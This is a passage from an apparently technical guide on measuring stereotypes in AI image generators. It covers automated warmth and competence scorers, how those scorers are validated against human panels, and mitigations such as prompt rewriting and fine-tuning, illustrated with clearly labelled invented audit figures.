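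The average score was below zero for every model except AltDiffusion, which its developers trained on several languages. The researchers also report that each of the other six models had a "strong" tendency to follow the language in two to six languages. That result is less informative because they defined "strong" as the lowest quarter of all model-language combinations, so some had to qualify.

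The score broadly agrees with people's judgements. Three annotators, from Germany, India and China, looked at 450 pictures and chose the culture that best described each one. The score matched their majority choice 74% of the time, or 79% when English prompts were excluded.

#### Why coverage differs between languages

The researchers then used a vision-language model to describe the pictures and compared the words typical of each language with the visual stereotypes in SeeGULL. FLUX.1-dev, the model that matched none of the Finnish stereotypes, matched 61.9% of the Chinese ones.

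These percentages reflect SeeGULL's list of stereotypes more than the model's behavior. The list has only one visual stereotype for Finns, the sauna, so the model could score only 0% or 100%. Nearly half of the Turkish entries have similar meanings, such as "angry", "fiery" and "violent", so a single angry face could match several of them.

The descriptions written without a list are more useful. They show how common forests were in the Finnish pictures. Trees appeared in more than 68% of those from one Stable Diffusion model. For Amharic, words such as "arid", "sandy" and "bush" applied to more than 20% of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures. Almost a quarter of Kandinsky 2.1's pictures from Chinese prompts had descriptions containing the word "blood", which is a problem even if it matches no known stereotype of Chinese people.

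All seven models are open, and most were designed only for English. A commercial system that translates or expands the prompt first may behave differently. The invented audit uses English for all its prompts, so prompt language can't explain differences between its panels. To study German prompts as well, the auditor should generate a second set of 360 pictures and show both sets to all four panels.

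### What an auditor can compare

The table below lists the comparisons, starting with the safest. The last column applies to the invented audit's current design of two items per scale and 60 people per panel.

| Comparison | What it requires | Can the invented audit make it? |
|---|---|---|
| Two countries' pictures, rated by the same panel | The items work the same way for both sets of pictures | Yes, as separate items; combined scales need more testing |
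| The order of countries in two panels | The items mean roughly the same in both panels, and neither panel favours particular countries | Yes, as a tentative result |
| The link between apparent wealth and competence in two panels | Metric invariance | Only after the larger survey |
| Differences from the unmarked pictures in two panels | Metric invariance, and the same panel shift for every country | Only after the larger survey and a test with country labels |
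| Raw averages from two panels | Scalar invariance, and evidence that neither panel scores everyone higher | No |
| The actual warmth or competence of two nationalities | Evidence about real people | No |

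## Replacing human raters with automated scores

The hypothetical audit needs 240 people to rate 360 pictures, and it needs a new round of ratings whenever the developer changes the image model. A program could score the new pictures in minutes, but its scores are useful only if they match human ratings.

An auditor can score each picture by comparing it with words for warmth and competence, by comparing a written description of it with those words, or by having a vision-language model rate it. All three methods rely on a model trained on pictures and text that people made, so the model may have learned the same stereotypes the auditor is looking for.

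### Comparing pictures with words

CLIP, which several audits in earlier sections used to classify pictures, consists of two neural networks. One turns a picture into a list of hundreds of numbers, called an embedding, and the other does the same for text. OpenAI trained them together on captioned pictures from the internet, so that a picture's embedding would be close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To compare two embeddings, a program scales each to a length of 1, multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds the products. The sum is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

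Lichtenberg, Gatt and Masthoff (2026), in *Beyond wheelchairs and blindfolds*, used CLIP to score pictures of disabled people for warmth and competence. Their benchmark, INCLUDE-BENCH, contains 119,680 pictures from 17 image models, with prompts such as "Photo of a disabled Person reading a book". They calculate the competence score in four steps:

1. They write text prompts with words for high competence, such as "confident" and "smart", and others with words for low competence, such as "lazy" and "ignorant".
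2. CLIP turns the prompts into embeddings, and they average each set to get z⁺ (high) and z⁻ (low).
3. They subtract one average from the other and scale the result to a length of 1. This gives the direction of competence: δ = (z⁺ − z⁻) / ‖z⁺ − z⁻‖, where ‖ ‖ means length.
4. They multiply the picture's embedding, I, by this direction: score = I · δ.

The warmth score works the same way, with words such as "friendly" and "trustworthy" at one end and "cold" and "selfish" at the other.

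Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, and the averages were (0.9, 0.1) for high competence and (0.6, 0.5) for low. Their difference, (0.3, −0.4), has a length of 0.5, so the direction is (0.6, −0.8). A picture with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. One with the embedding (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = −0.28, so it is closer to the low-competence words. As with human ratings, only differences between pictures are informative, so a score of 0 does not mean that people would consider the person to be of average competence.

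In INCLUDE-BENCH, pictures of "disabled", "impaired" and "mobility impaired" people scored lowest on both warmth and competence. Pictures whose prompts mentioned no impairment scored highest on competence. Lichtenberg and colleagues conclude that image models reproduce real stereotypes of disabled people. However, surveys usually find that people see disabled people as warm but not very competent, whereas these pictures scored low on both. Lichtenberg and colleagues point out that people also show negative associations on both dimensions in implicit tests. A simpler explanation is that the warmth and competence directions both run from insults to compliments, so both partly measure how positive a picture looks in general. Ratings from people could help decide between these explanations, but the benchmark includes none from disabled people.

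CLIP also gave its highest prompt-matching scores to the groups of pictures full of wheelchairs (0.22 and 0.24, against 0.16 to 0.20 for the other groups). It similarly gave higher scores to pictures with traditional clothes in Alsudais's nationality set.

#### Comparing pictures with other pictures

An earlier method, the Text-to-Image Association Test (T2IAT) of 2023, adapts the Implicit Association Test by replacing reaction times with similarities between pictures. To test whether an image model associates science with men, for example, researchers generate pictures of people studying science and people studying art without naming a gender, then generate pictures of men and of women studying each subject.

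Suppose the science pictures have an average similarity of 0.80 to the pictures of men and 0.74 to those of women, and the art pictures 0.75 and 0.78. The association between science and men is then (0.80 − 0.74) − (0.75 − 0.78) = 0.09. To check whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffle the science and art pictures many times and see how often they get a difference at least this large.

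An auditor could use the same method to test whether generated images of Germans look more like generated images of "a competent person" than images of Nigerians do. But the image model being audited would also produce the images of competent people. If it always drew them in suits, the test would mostly measure how often it draws each nationality in a suit.

### Smiles, lighting and race

*Social perception of faces in a vision-language model* (Hausladen, Knott and colleagues, 2024) tests how CLIP responds when only one feature of a face changes. It uses 18,000 synthetic faces that other researchers had made from 100 starting points. Each starting point had Asian, Black and white versions of a man and a woman, and each of these six faces had variants with a different age, smile, lighting or head position.

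The researchers measured each face's similarity to prompts such as "a photo of a friendly person", using adjectives from both the Stereotype Content Model (SCM) and the ABC model. They then subtracted the face's similarity to the same prompt without the adjective. This correction was necessary because Asian women's faces had the highest similarity to "a photo of a person" and Black men's the lowest. Without it, almost any adjective would seem to fit Asian women better than Black men.

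Smiling changed the scores more than age did, and lighting changed them about as much as age. The effect of smiling is reasonable, since people also find smiling faces friendlier. The effect of lighting is more worrying, but it raised or lowered the scores for positive and negative words together (a correlation of 0.93). Subtracting the scores for negative words from those for positive words, as Lichtenberg and colleagues do, should therefore remove much of it.

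A harder problem is that the same smile affected scores differently depending on race and gender. Black women's faces had the lowest competence scores of any group when they smiled least and the highest when they smiled most. A bigger smile made men's faces less similar to the negative words for communion, such as dishonesty, but made Asian and Black women's faces more similar to them. CLIP's scale apparently lacks measurement invariance, meaning that it does not work the same way for every group. A difference in scores between generated images of South Korean and German women could therefore come from CLIP rather than from the images.

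Hausladen and colleagues describe CLIP's judgments as human-like, but they compared those judgments with published studies rather than with people's ratings of the same faces. Some of the effects of age also differed from those reported in the studies.

CLIPScore, which measures how well a picture matches its prompt, can also stay steady while people see pictures getting worse. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) had image models edit pictures five times in a row to make them represent one of six countries. Seventeen experts rated the pictures of their own country for image quality and cultural representation. From the first picture to the last, CLIPScore rose by 0.7% on average, while the experts' ratings fell by 44%.

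Across the pictures, CLIPScore and the experts' ratings correlated at 0.42. The paper calls this correlation moderate, and it means CLIPScore accounts for only about 18% of the variation in the ratings. Part of the mismatch comes from repeated editing, which damages a picture's quality even when the picture still matches its prompt. A CLIP score for competence might agree with human raters more or less closely.

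### Scoring a description of the picture

Instead of comparing the picture itself with words, an auditor can have a vision-language model describe it and then score the description. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Stereotype Content Analysis on Color-related Social Bias*, did this with eight open models. They wanted to find stereotypes in the models that wrote the descriptions, but the same steps could score pictures in an audit:

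1. The vision-language model receives a picture and the instruction "Describe this person objectively."
2. Another model turns the description into an embedding, x.
3. The same model embeds the SCM's words for warmth, such as "friendly" and "sincere", and for competence, such as "capable" and "intelligent". The average of each set, scaled to a length of 1, gives the directions w and c.
4. A program calculates the description's similarity to each direction, d_w = x · w and d_c = x · c, and the overlap between the directions, d = w · c.
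5. It removes the overlap from both scores:

warmth = (d_w − d × d_c) / (1 − d²)

competence = (d_c − d × d_w) / (1 − d²)

The last step is necessary because the words for warmth and competence have related meanings. Suppose the overlap is 0.5, and a description has a similarity of 0.4 to the warmth words and 0.2 to the competence words. Its warmth score is (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.2) / 0.75 = 0.4. Its competence score is (0.2 − 0.5 × 0.4) / 0.75 = 0, because the description resembled the competence words only through their overlap with the warmth words.

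Unlike INCLUDE-BENCH, this method uses only positive words. Text embedding models often place opposites such as "capable" and "incapable" close together, because people use them in similar sentences. A high score may therefore mean that a description is largely about competence, whether it calls the person competent or incompetent. In Nicolas and colleagues' terms, the score may mix direction with representativeness.

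#### What red and blue do to the scores

Choi and colleagues generated 18,360 pictures of people at work, in matching sets where only gender, race or the main colour changed. With all eight models, blue pictures scored lower for competence than red ones and higher for warmth. The differences are small (the published test statistics, with about 6,120 pairs of red and blue pictures, imply about 0.05 to 0.19 standard deviations), but they could still affect a comparison between countries. If an image model put red lanterns in every picture of China, the lanterns alone might make the people score as slightly less warm.

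The results for gender are harder to believe. Women scored higher than men for competence with seven of the eight models, and men scored higher for warmth with six. This reverses the usual stereotype of women as warm and men as competent. The models may really describe women as more competent, since words such as "confident" and "strong" were linked to pictures of women. But "intellectual" and "responsibility" were linked to men, and "graceful" and "elegant" to women, which does not fit the scores well.

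As evidence for their method, Choi and colleagues show that the scores correlate only weakly with a standard measure of how positive a description sounds (0.01 for competence and 0.19 for warmth). This check is useful, but random numbers would also correlate weakly with sentiment. Only a comparison with human ratings could show that the scores measure warmth and competence.

Descriptions have one advantage over CLIP scores because an auditor can read them. If pictures of Ethiopians score low, the descriptions may show that the model kept mentioning worn clothes. The auditor could also code the descriptions with the dictionaries used for the human panels' open answers, which would make it easier to see what the model mentions and what it omits. However, the word "objectively" in the instruction may make a model less likely to give the kind of impression an audit needs.

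### Asking a model for a rating

The most direct method is to ask a vision-language model to score the picture. For IMPLICIT-Bench, Dai and colleagues gave Qwen3-VL and Gemma-4 a picture and a stereotype, such as the belief that movers are men. The models rated how strongly the picture showed the stereotype, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely).

To check these ratings, Dai and colleagues had 12 student volunteers from their research group rate 300 of the pictures, drawn from 100 of the benchmark's sets of three prompts, on the same scale. The students did not know which prompt had produced which picture. The models' ratings correlated with the students' average ratings at 0.76 and 0.78.

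Whether that is good depends on how well the students agreed with each other. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.65 between pairs of students. From this, one can estimate how well a single student would agree with the average of the other 11:

√11 × 0.65 / √(1 + 10 × 0.65) = 0.79

Overall, then, each model agreed with the group about as well as another student would have. The results look different when the pictures are split by the kind of stereotype:

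| Pictures | One student (estimate) | Qwen3-VL | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 300 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Race, gender, profession and age (228) | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| All other kinds (72) | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Nationality only (6) | – | 0.02 | 0.59 |

The overall figure is high mainly because 76 of the 100 sets concerned race, gender, profession or age, which are usually easy to see. A set about movers includes a prompt for a man and one for a woman, so a model that can tell men from women will get most of the ratings roughly right. Nationality is rarely as easy to see. The correlations for nationality are weak evidence because they are based on only six pictures, and the students hardly agreed about those pictures (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11).

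#### Large errors and different judges

Even when the correlation is high, a model's ratings of single pictures can also be far off. On average, the models' ratings were about one point away from the students' average. The students saw a strong racial stereotype in a picture from the prompt "A person driving a golf cart to help someone on a resort path" and gave it an average of 4.25, while Qwen3-VL gave it 0. For masculine stereotyping, the students gave 0.42 to a picture of a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall, but both models gave it 4, apparently because of the trophies.

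The scores also depend on which model does the rating. Scores from a third model, InternVL3, correlated with the students' ratings at only 0.46. For pictures from neutral prompts, its scores averaged 1.65, about half of Qwen3-VL's average of 3.22 for the same pictures.

Dai and colleagues therefore based their main results on a simpler question, in which the model chose one of two attributes or "neither" without being told which attribute was the stereotype. Qwen3-VL chose the stereotype for 52.5% of the neutral pictures and GPT-5.4 for 37.0%. The two models chose opposite attributes for fewer than 1% of all the pictures, so they differed mostly in how often they answered "neither". As with human panels, an auditor shouldn't compare one model's percentage for Germany with another model's percentage for Nigeria.

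These judges also had a different task from the panels in the invented audit. They rated how strongly a picture showed a stereotype the researchers had named, while the panels rate how warm and competent a person looks. An auditor can ask a model to rate warmth and competence instead, but Dai and colleagues' correlations would not be evidence of how well it does so.

### Skin tone is easier than competence

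Automated scores are most convincing for features that have a correct answer. *Colorism in Multimodal AI* (Maurya, Shukla and Panat, 2026) compared skin tone ratings by three models and 60 people, using photographs of real people with known skin tones. Both groups used the Monk Skin Tone scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

| Rater | Average error (points) | Correct as light, medium or dark |
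|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.93 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.98 | 79% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.35 | 71% |
| Best person | 1.20 | 72% |
| Average person | 1.46 | 59% |

All three models did better than the average volunteer, and two did better than the best volunteer. The volunteers answered a survey advertised in university buildings, so trained annotators might have done better. The comparison also leaves out missing answers, and GPT-4o mini gave no usable answer for about a quarter of the photographs, partly because it sometimes refused.

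Maurya and colleagues then used GPT-5 mini to score 2,515 generated portraits of people in 210 occupations. When the prompt mentioned a low-income family instead of a high-income one, the average skin tone was 0.79 to 1.61 points darker for all three image generators. An average error of 0.93 points is not necessarily a problem here, because random errors mostly cancel out over hundreds of portraits.

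A systematic error would not cancel out. If GPT-5 mini scored the same skin as darker when a person wore shabby clothes, the error would create or exaggerate a difference in skin tone between rich and poor. The test on real photographs can't rule this out, because it did not compare the same person in rich and poor surroundings. Maurya and colleagues also acknowledge that the model may score generated faces differently from real ones. An auditor could check whether clothes and surroundings affect the scores by cropping the portraits to the face and scoring them again.

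Competence is even harder to score automatically, because an invented person has no true level of competence. A score can only be checked against the impression people get from the picture.

### Is the stereotype in the picture or in the scorer?

Suppose a scoring model gives pictures of Nigerians low scores for competence. The image generator may have drawn them in ways that make people see them as less competent, the scoring model may associate dark skin or Nigerian clothes with low competence, or both. Some image generators use part of CLIP to interpret prompts, so a generator and a CLIP-based scorer can share the same associations.

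An automated scorer is therefore like another panel of raters. As with the Indian panel in the previous section, subtracting the score for unmarked pictures does not remove a shift that affects only one country. Adding more pictures does not help either, because the scorer makes the same mistake each time.

### How to validate a scorer

In the invented audit, four panels have already rated the 360 pictures, so the auditor can test an automated scorer against their ratings before relying on it for new pictures. An auditor without such ratings should have people rate a subset of the pictures from each country.

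The auditor asks the model the same question the panels answered, "How competent does this person look?", on the same scale from 1 to 5. If the auditor wants to try several wordings, it is better to use the pilot pictures, so that the 360 pictures remain a fair test.

**Comparing the scorer with each panel separately shows which panels it might replace.** If the scores agree well with the German and American panels but poorly with the Nigerian one, the scorer can at best replace the first two. With the panel reliability of 0.67 from the earlier example, even a perfect scorer would correlate with the panel's ratings at only about √0.67, or 0.82.

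Agreement between automated scores and human ratings should be checked within each nationality, because a correlation over all the pictures can be misleading. Suppose differences between countries make up 30% of the variation in a panel's ratings. A scorer that recognised only the country, and gave every picture the panel's average for that country, would have an overall correlation of √0.3, or about 0.55. It would be useless within each country, since it could not, for example, tell a picture that makes a Nigerian look competent from one that does not.

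Automated scores can agree with human raters much more for some countries than for others. *Exposing Blindspots* describes a scorer that finds Wikipedia text about a cultural topic, writes yes-or-no questions from it and answers them for each picture. The paper reports that the scorer and the experts chose the same best picture out of four 73.8% of the time. For one image model, FLUX.1, agreement was 77.1% for South Korea but only 27.3% for Kenya, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

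**An auditor can score the same pictures with and without a country label, as in the label test for human panels.** The auditor runs the scorer once with only the picture, once with the added sentence "This person is from Nigeria", and once with the same sentence naming a false country. With CLIP, the auditor can put the country in the text prompts instead. For scores based on descriptions, the country can go in the instruction.

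The invented results for competence might look like this. Each gap is the difference from the unmarked pictures.

| Pictures from prompts naming | Gap, German panel | Gap, scorer without label | Gap, scorer with true label | Correlation between scorer and panel within the country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.25 | 0.58 |
| India | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.55 |
| Nigeria | −0.30 | −0.75 | −1.00 | 0.15 |

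The label raises the scores for Germans by 0.15 and lowers those for Nigerians by 0.25, so the scorer responds to the names of the countries. Leaving out the label removes that effect, but the gap for Nigeria is still 0.45 points larger than the German panel's. The scorer may be reacting to skin colour or clothing, or the German panel may have been too polite to give Nigerians low ratings. The auditor needs the other panels to help decide between these explanations. If all four panels put the gap near 0.30, the scorer is the more likely cause.

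The auditor could test this more directly with faces like those in Hausladen and colleagues' study, which differ in apparent race but not in smile or lighting. People would need to rate those faces too, since they may also respond to race.

With 40 pictures per country, the correlations are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for India's 0.55 runs from about 0.29 to 0.74, and the one for Nigeria's 0.15 runs from about −0.17 to 0.44, so the two overlap. With 100 pictures per country and the same correlations, the intervals would not overlap.

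A sensible standard for the correlation between automated scores and human ratings is the correlation between two human panels. If the Indian and German panels' ratings of the Nigerian pictures correlate at 0.50, a scorer that correlates with each panel at only 0.15 is a poor substitute for either.

A comparison between countries needs the same raters for all the pictures, so the auditor can't use the scorer for Germany and India and people for Nigeria. The scorer could still help find unusual pictures for people to look at, or compare two versions of an image model on pictures of Germans. The auditor should still have people rate a sample from the new version, because a scorer that worked on the old pictures may fail on the new ones.

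## Testing what a mitigation changes

A developer who learns that an image generator mostly shows Ethiopians in traditional dress might instruct the language model that revises its prompts not to mention clothes. If the next pictures show more jeans, the mitigation has changed the clothes, but it may not have changed how competent the people look or what viewers think of Ethiopians.

| What a mitigation can change | How to measure it | What remains unknown |
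|---|---|---|
| The text of the prompt | Compare the revised prompts before and after | Whether the image model adds the same clichés by itself |
| Visible features | Count them in the pictures | Whether people judge the person differently |
| Judgements of the person shown | Ask raters who don't know which version they see | Whether viewers apply those judgements to real people |
| Beliefs and behaviour of viewers | Show different pictures to randomly chosen groups | How long the effect lasts |

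No published study seems to have followed one mitigation for nationality prompts through all four.

### Rewriting prompts to remove stereotypes

In *Can we Debias Social Stereotypes in AI-Generated Images?*, Barve, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested an automatic fix that changes only the prompt. They started with 100 short prompts, including 34 about nationalities, such as "a photo of a Bangladeshi person". DALL-E 3, Midjourney 6.1 and Stability AI Core each generated four images per prompt.

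GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts both text and pictures, then answered a list of yes-or-no questions about each set of four. For nationalities there were 12 questions, all about whether the pictures reinforced a negative stereotype. They covered gender, age, socioeconomic status, objects, profession, skin tone, clothing, expression, food, habits, lifestyle and power. The Social Stereotype Index (SSI) is the share of questions answered "yes":

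SSI = number of "yes" answers / number of questions

After scoring each set, GPT-4o rewrote the prompt to address the stereotypes it had found, and the same generators drew new pictures. The average SSI for nationality prompts fell by 61%, from 0.36 to 0.14, or from about 4.3 "yes" answers out of 12 to 1.7. Stereotypes about clothing, lifestyle and objects each fell by about two-thirds.

The first pictures of Bangladeshis were often set in markets and rural areas, while the new ones were set in cityscapes, at social events and in corporate offices. But the rewritten prompt had asked for a "confident" person, "dressed smartly", in a city. "Confident" is one of the competence items in the Stereotype Content Model (SCM), so higher competence ratings for these pictures would partly show that the image model had followed the prompt. If a developer used similar wording for every country, a smartly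 dressed person in a city would become the new cliché. Barve and colleagues also noticed that the new pictures were more generic and often showed several people instead of one, which would make them harder to rate.

#### The same questions for the fix and the score

GPT-4o used the 12 questions to find stereotypes, rewrote the prompts to remove them, and then scored the result with the same questions. The SSI could therefore fall even if the new prompts added a stereotype that none of the questions covers. Barve and colleagues had also used GPT-4o to help write the questions, so any stereotype it tends to miss could go undetected at every step.

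Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's answers for a sample of 90 sets. For nationality prompts, they agreed with 87.7% of its answers about the original pictures and 86.6% of those about the new ones. The second figure is less reassuring because GPT-4o answered "no" about 86% of the time for the new pictures. If the researchers found stereotypes about as often as it did, a program that always answered "no" would have agreed with them almost as often.

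The 61% fall is therefore good evidence that the pictures changed in the ways GPT-4o had specified, but weaker evidence that they became less stereotyped in general. A stronger test would use questions that had not been given to the rewriting model, answered by people who did not know which pictures were new. It would also need a control in which the model adds an equal amount of neutral detail, such as the weather or the lighting, because any extra detail might displace some clichés.

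#### Pictures that match expectations

Barve and colleagues also interviewed 17 people in the United States. Participants first described what they expected to see for several prompts, then looked at the pictures without knowing that AI had made them. For "a French person", one expected narrow streets, balconies and a small café, and perhaps the Eiffel Tower. Another expected a Bangladeshi person to have facial hair and dark skin. Stereotyped pictures often matched these expectations better, even for people who said they wanted more diversity.

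Each participant then compared original and new pictures for nine prompts. They preferred the new pictures in 72 of the 153 comparisons and the original ones in 66, with no clear preference in the other 15. Some of the prompts were about occupations and adjectives, so these totals don't show which pictures people prefer for prompts about nationalities.

A picture can match an American's expectations of Bangladesh without being accurate. The participant who expected facial hair was unsure what Bangladeshis look like and had thought of Indian friends. Stereotypes are expectations, so stereotyped pictures unsurprisingly felt right to people who held those stereotypes. Developers still have a practical problem, because users who find the new pictures wrong may add the clichés back through their prompts.

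### When prompt revision adds the stereotypes

Barve and colleagues added a rewriting step to reduce stereotypes, but the revision steps already built into commercial systems can increase them. To measure this, Urman and colleagues wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", on 14 topics ranging from housing to policing. They made 32 versions of each prompt, one in English with no country and one for each of 31 combinations of a place and a language, such as Finland in Finnish and Finland in Swedish. They sent the resulting 8,960 prompts to DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Google's Imagen 4 in March 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026, and saved the revised prompts.

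Their first score, markedness, measures how far naming a country moves the revised prompt away from the default:

markedness = 1 − cos(e₀, e₁)

Here e₀ and e₁ are the embeddings of the revised prompts for "a living room" and "a living room in Italy", and cos is their cosine similarity. If the similarity is 0.7, markedness is 0.3. A high score is not necessarily bad, because living rooms differ between countries.

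The second score, flattening, measures whether revision keeps using the same few words for a country:

flattening = (prevalence + spread) / 2

Spread, as described earlier, is the share of prompts that receive any of a country's ten most distinctive words. Prevalence is the share of the different words added for that country that are distinctive. A word counts as distinctive if it is much more common in that country's revised prompts than in other countries', with a score in the top quarter.

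#### Snow in Finland, pyramids in Egypt

The United States had the lowest markedness in all three systems, at 0.21 to 0.31, so its revised prompts were closest to those that named no country. Finland had the highest, reaching 0.47 for Finnish prompts in DALL-E 3, followed closely by Middle Eastern and North African countries. Language may explain part of this, since the American prompts and those that named no country were both in English. The British prompts, also in English, had the second-lowest scores (0.24 to 0.35).

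The countries ranked differently on flattening. Switzerland was only moderately marked, but its flattening scores were above 0.48 in all three languages and all three systems. The highest single score was 0.55, for Finland in Swedish. Revision added snow, pines and birches to Finnish prompts, even those about advertising or politics. It added the Alps, chalets and fondue to Swiss prompts, and ancient imagery of pyramids, sphinxes and hieroglyphs to Egyptian ones. The United States was among the least flattened countries.

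The Swiss and Finnish scores are high because of spread. The ten most distinctive words reached 77% to 96% of Swiss and Nordic prompts, but only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive. Urman and colleagues say that only high values on both parts indicate flattening. The ordinary average they use does not penalise imbalance, although they say they chose it for that purpose. Values of 0.18 and 0.90 average 0.54, the same as two values of 0.54. A geometric mean, the square root of the two values' product, would give 0.40 for the unbalanced pair and 0.54 for the balanced one. Switzerland's high rank therefore depends partly on the formula. Spread is easier for an auditor to interpret by itself, because a high value for Switzerland means that nearly every Swiss prompt received an Alpine word.

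#### Two versions of a prompt in the same image model

Urman and colleagues gave two open image models, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev, both the original prompts and GPT-Image's revisions of them, and compared the resulting pictures. A vision-language model described every picture. The table shows how often some words appeared in the descriptions.

| Country and word | Image model | Original prompts | Revised prompts |
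|---|---|---|---|
| UK, "jack" (as in Union Jack) | Flux | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| UK, "jack" | SDXL | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| Australia, "desert" | Flux | 0% | 14.3% |
| United States, "suburban" | Flux | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| India, "kurta" (a long shirt) | Flux | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| India, "unpaved" | SDXL | 6.7% | 0% |

In each model, 13 to 15 words became clearly more common after revision, and only one or two became rarer. The image model and settings stayed the same, so the revised text must have caused these changes.

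The pictures' markedness also rose for all four countries with Flux and for all but India with SDXL. Their flattening scores rose in every case, most for the UK. But some of the published flattening scores for pictures are above 1, which is impossible for an average of two shares. They are probably sums, which would mean they can't be compared with the scores for the revised prompts.

This causal test covers only four English-speaking countries and one system's prompt revisions. Urman and colleagues added a smaller test for Switzerland to separate the effects of revision and translation. They compared prompts in German, French and Italian with English prompts that named Switzerland, and then with revised versions of those English prompts. The revised prompts introduced lederhosen and fondue, while changing the language mostly added generic words such as "billboard" and "stovetop".

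The study did not include this test for Finland or Egypt. For those countries, it shows that prompt revision adds clichés to the text, but not how many of the clichés in the pictures result from revision. Across the three commercial systems, 33% to 46% of the most distinctive words in the descriptions of a country's pictures were also among the most distinctive in its revised prompts. The rest could have come from the image model or from the model that described the pictures.

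Removing clichés from revised prompts would only partly fix the problem, because Flux drew bindis and dhotis for India even from the original prompts. Alsudais found that when pictures showed traditional clothes, their revised prompts often included the word "traditional", which raises the question of how many would still show such clothes without it.

#### Would warmth and competence ratings change?

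Raters could not score many of the 280 prompts for warmth or competence, because pictures of some subjects, such as a living room, need not contain a person. Even when a picture does contain a person, most of the added words describe weather, buildings or food. The predictions below are untested, but they follow from the SCM's finding that people see high-status groups as competent.

| Detail in the picture | Likely effect on ratings | Better way to detect it |
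|---|---|---|
| Snow and birches in Finland | Little on warmth or competence | Counts or open answers |
| Chalets and fondue in Switzerland | Little, or slightly flattering | Counts, or asking Swiss raters |
| Pyramids behind an Egyptian jogger | Little on warmth or competence | Open answers, if viewers mention ancient history |
| Robes in a Saudi office | Higher ratings for "traditional"; competence could go either way | Items about beliefs |
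| Bare feet and unpaved roads in India | Lower status, and so lower competence | Status and competence scales |

The Indian pictures show why an auditor needs both a count of clichés and ratings from a panel. With SDXL, revising the prompts added marigolds and rickshaws but also removed the unpaved roads, and "barefoot" was distinctive only of the pictures from the original prompts. Revision made the pictures worse by the count, yet a panel might rate the people in them as more competent. A developer who turned revision off to remove the marigolds and rickshaws might bring back the unpaved roads and bare feet.

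### Changing the image model

Developers can also fine-tune the image model itself, which means training it further on a smaller set of pictures. In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) found that SDXL drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and brown skin, so they fine-tuned it on varied photographs of real faces from the photo-sharing site Flickr. The average similarity between pictures of Middle Eastern people fell from 0.61 to 0.41, and between pictures of Latino people from 0.54 to 0.39.

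They used their own race classifier both to label the training photographs and to measure the similarity of the results, so this test has a milder form of the problem in Barve and colleagues' study. Similarity scores also don't show whether the people in the images look more or less competent.

A developer could instead fine-tune a model on photographs from one country, but the result would depend on who took them and why. Tourists' pictures of Ethiopia might bring back the traditional dress, and stock photographs from offices in Addis Ababa might leave out most Ethiopians.

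#### Forcing variety

A quicker approach is to decide in advance the mix of people the system should generate. When AlDahoul and colleagues prompted SDXL for "a photo of a person", 47% of the people in the images looked white and only 3% looked Asian. They fine-tuned 12 versions of the model, one for each combination of six racial categories and two genders, and had the system pick one at random for each request. The categories then appeared about equally often.

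Random selection can help with missing groups but does little about narrow portrayals. AlDahoul and colleagues trained the 12 versions on SDXL's own pictures, so Middle Eastern men may appear more often and still all have beards. Random selection also makes no sense for a prompt that names a nationality, since a sixth of the people in pictures of Nigeria would look East Asian or Southeast Asian.

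Prompt revision can also force variety. Urman and colleagues give an example in which DALL-E 3 revised the prompt "a family" to describe an East Asian mother, a Caucasian father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children, which is a possible family but an odd default.

The best-known failure of this approach came in February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini chatbot for pictures of German soldiers from the Second World War and received a racially diverse group. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

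OpenAI's 2025 addendum tries to make that distinction by testing some prompts for variety and others for the lack of it. Its "stereotypical Indian person" example showed that this is hard to get right. Developers who use GPT-Image can choose which language model revises the prompt, so an auditor can keep the image model the same and test whether changing the language model or its instructions produces fewer clichés.

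### The invented audit: before and after

Suppose the developer in the invented audit tells the revision model not to describe clothing unless the user has mentioned it. To test this mitigation, the auditor generates 40 new pictures of Ethiopians in the same five scenes, and 40 new unmarked pictures, since the instruction may change those too. The German panel then rates the old and new pictures together in random order, because ratings collected months apart could differ for reasons unrelated to the pictures.

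| Invented result | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ethiopians in traditional dress | 28 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Competence gap from the unmarked pictures | −0.60 | −0.50 |

The share of pictures showing traditional dress fell from 70% to 20%, a drop of 50 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 31 to 69).

The change in competence is much less certain, because it depends on four averages: Ethiopians and unmarked pictures, both before and after. With the earlier standard deviation of 0.6 and 40 independent pictures in each set, the standard error is:

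0.6 × √(4/40) = 0.19

The 95% interval for the change is then 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.19, or about −0.27 to 0.47. The mitigation may have closed most of the gap, done nothing or made it wider. The auditor can report that the clothes changed, but can't say whether the people look more competent. The result also doesn't show that the mitigation failed to change competence ratings. To show that any effect is negligible, the auditor would have to decide beforehand what size of change is too small to matter, such as 0.20 points, and get an interval entirely between −0.20 and 0.20.

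The true uncertainty is probably larger, because pictures from the same prompt resemble each other. With the design effect of 2.4 from the earlier calculation, the interval widens to about −0.48 to 0.68. Even if the mitigation removed the whole gap of 0.60, the audit would have only about a 50% chance of detecting the change. Comparing old and new pictures scene by scene could help if scenes that scored low before the change still tend to score low after it.

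#### A misleading success

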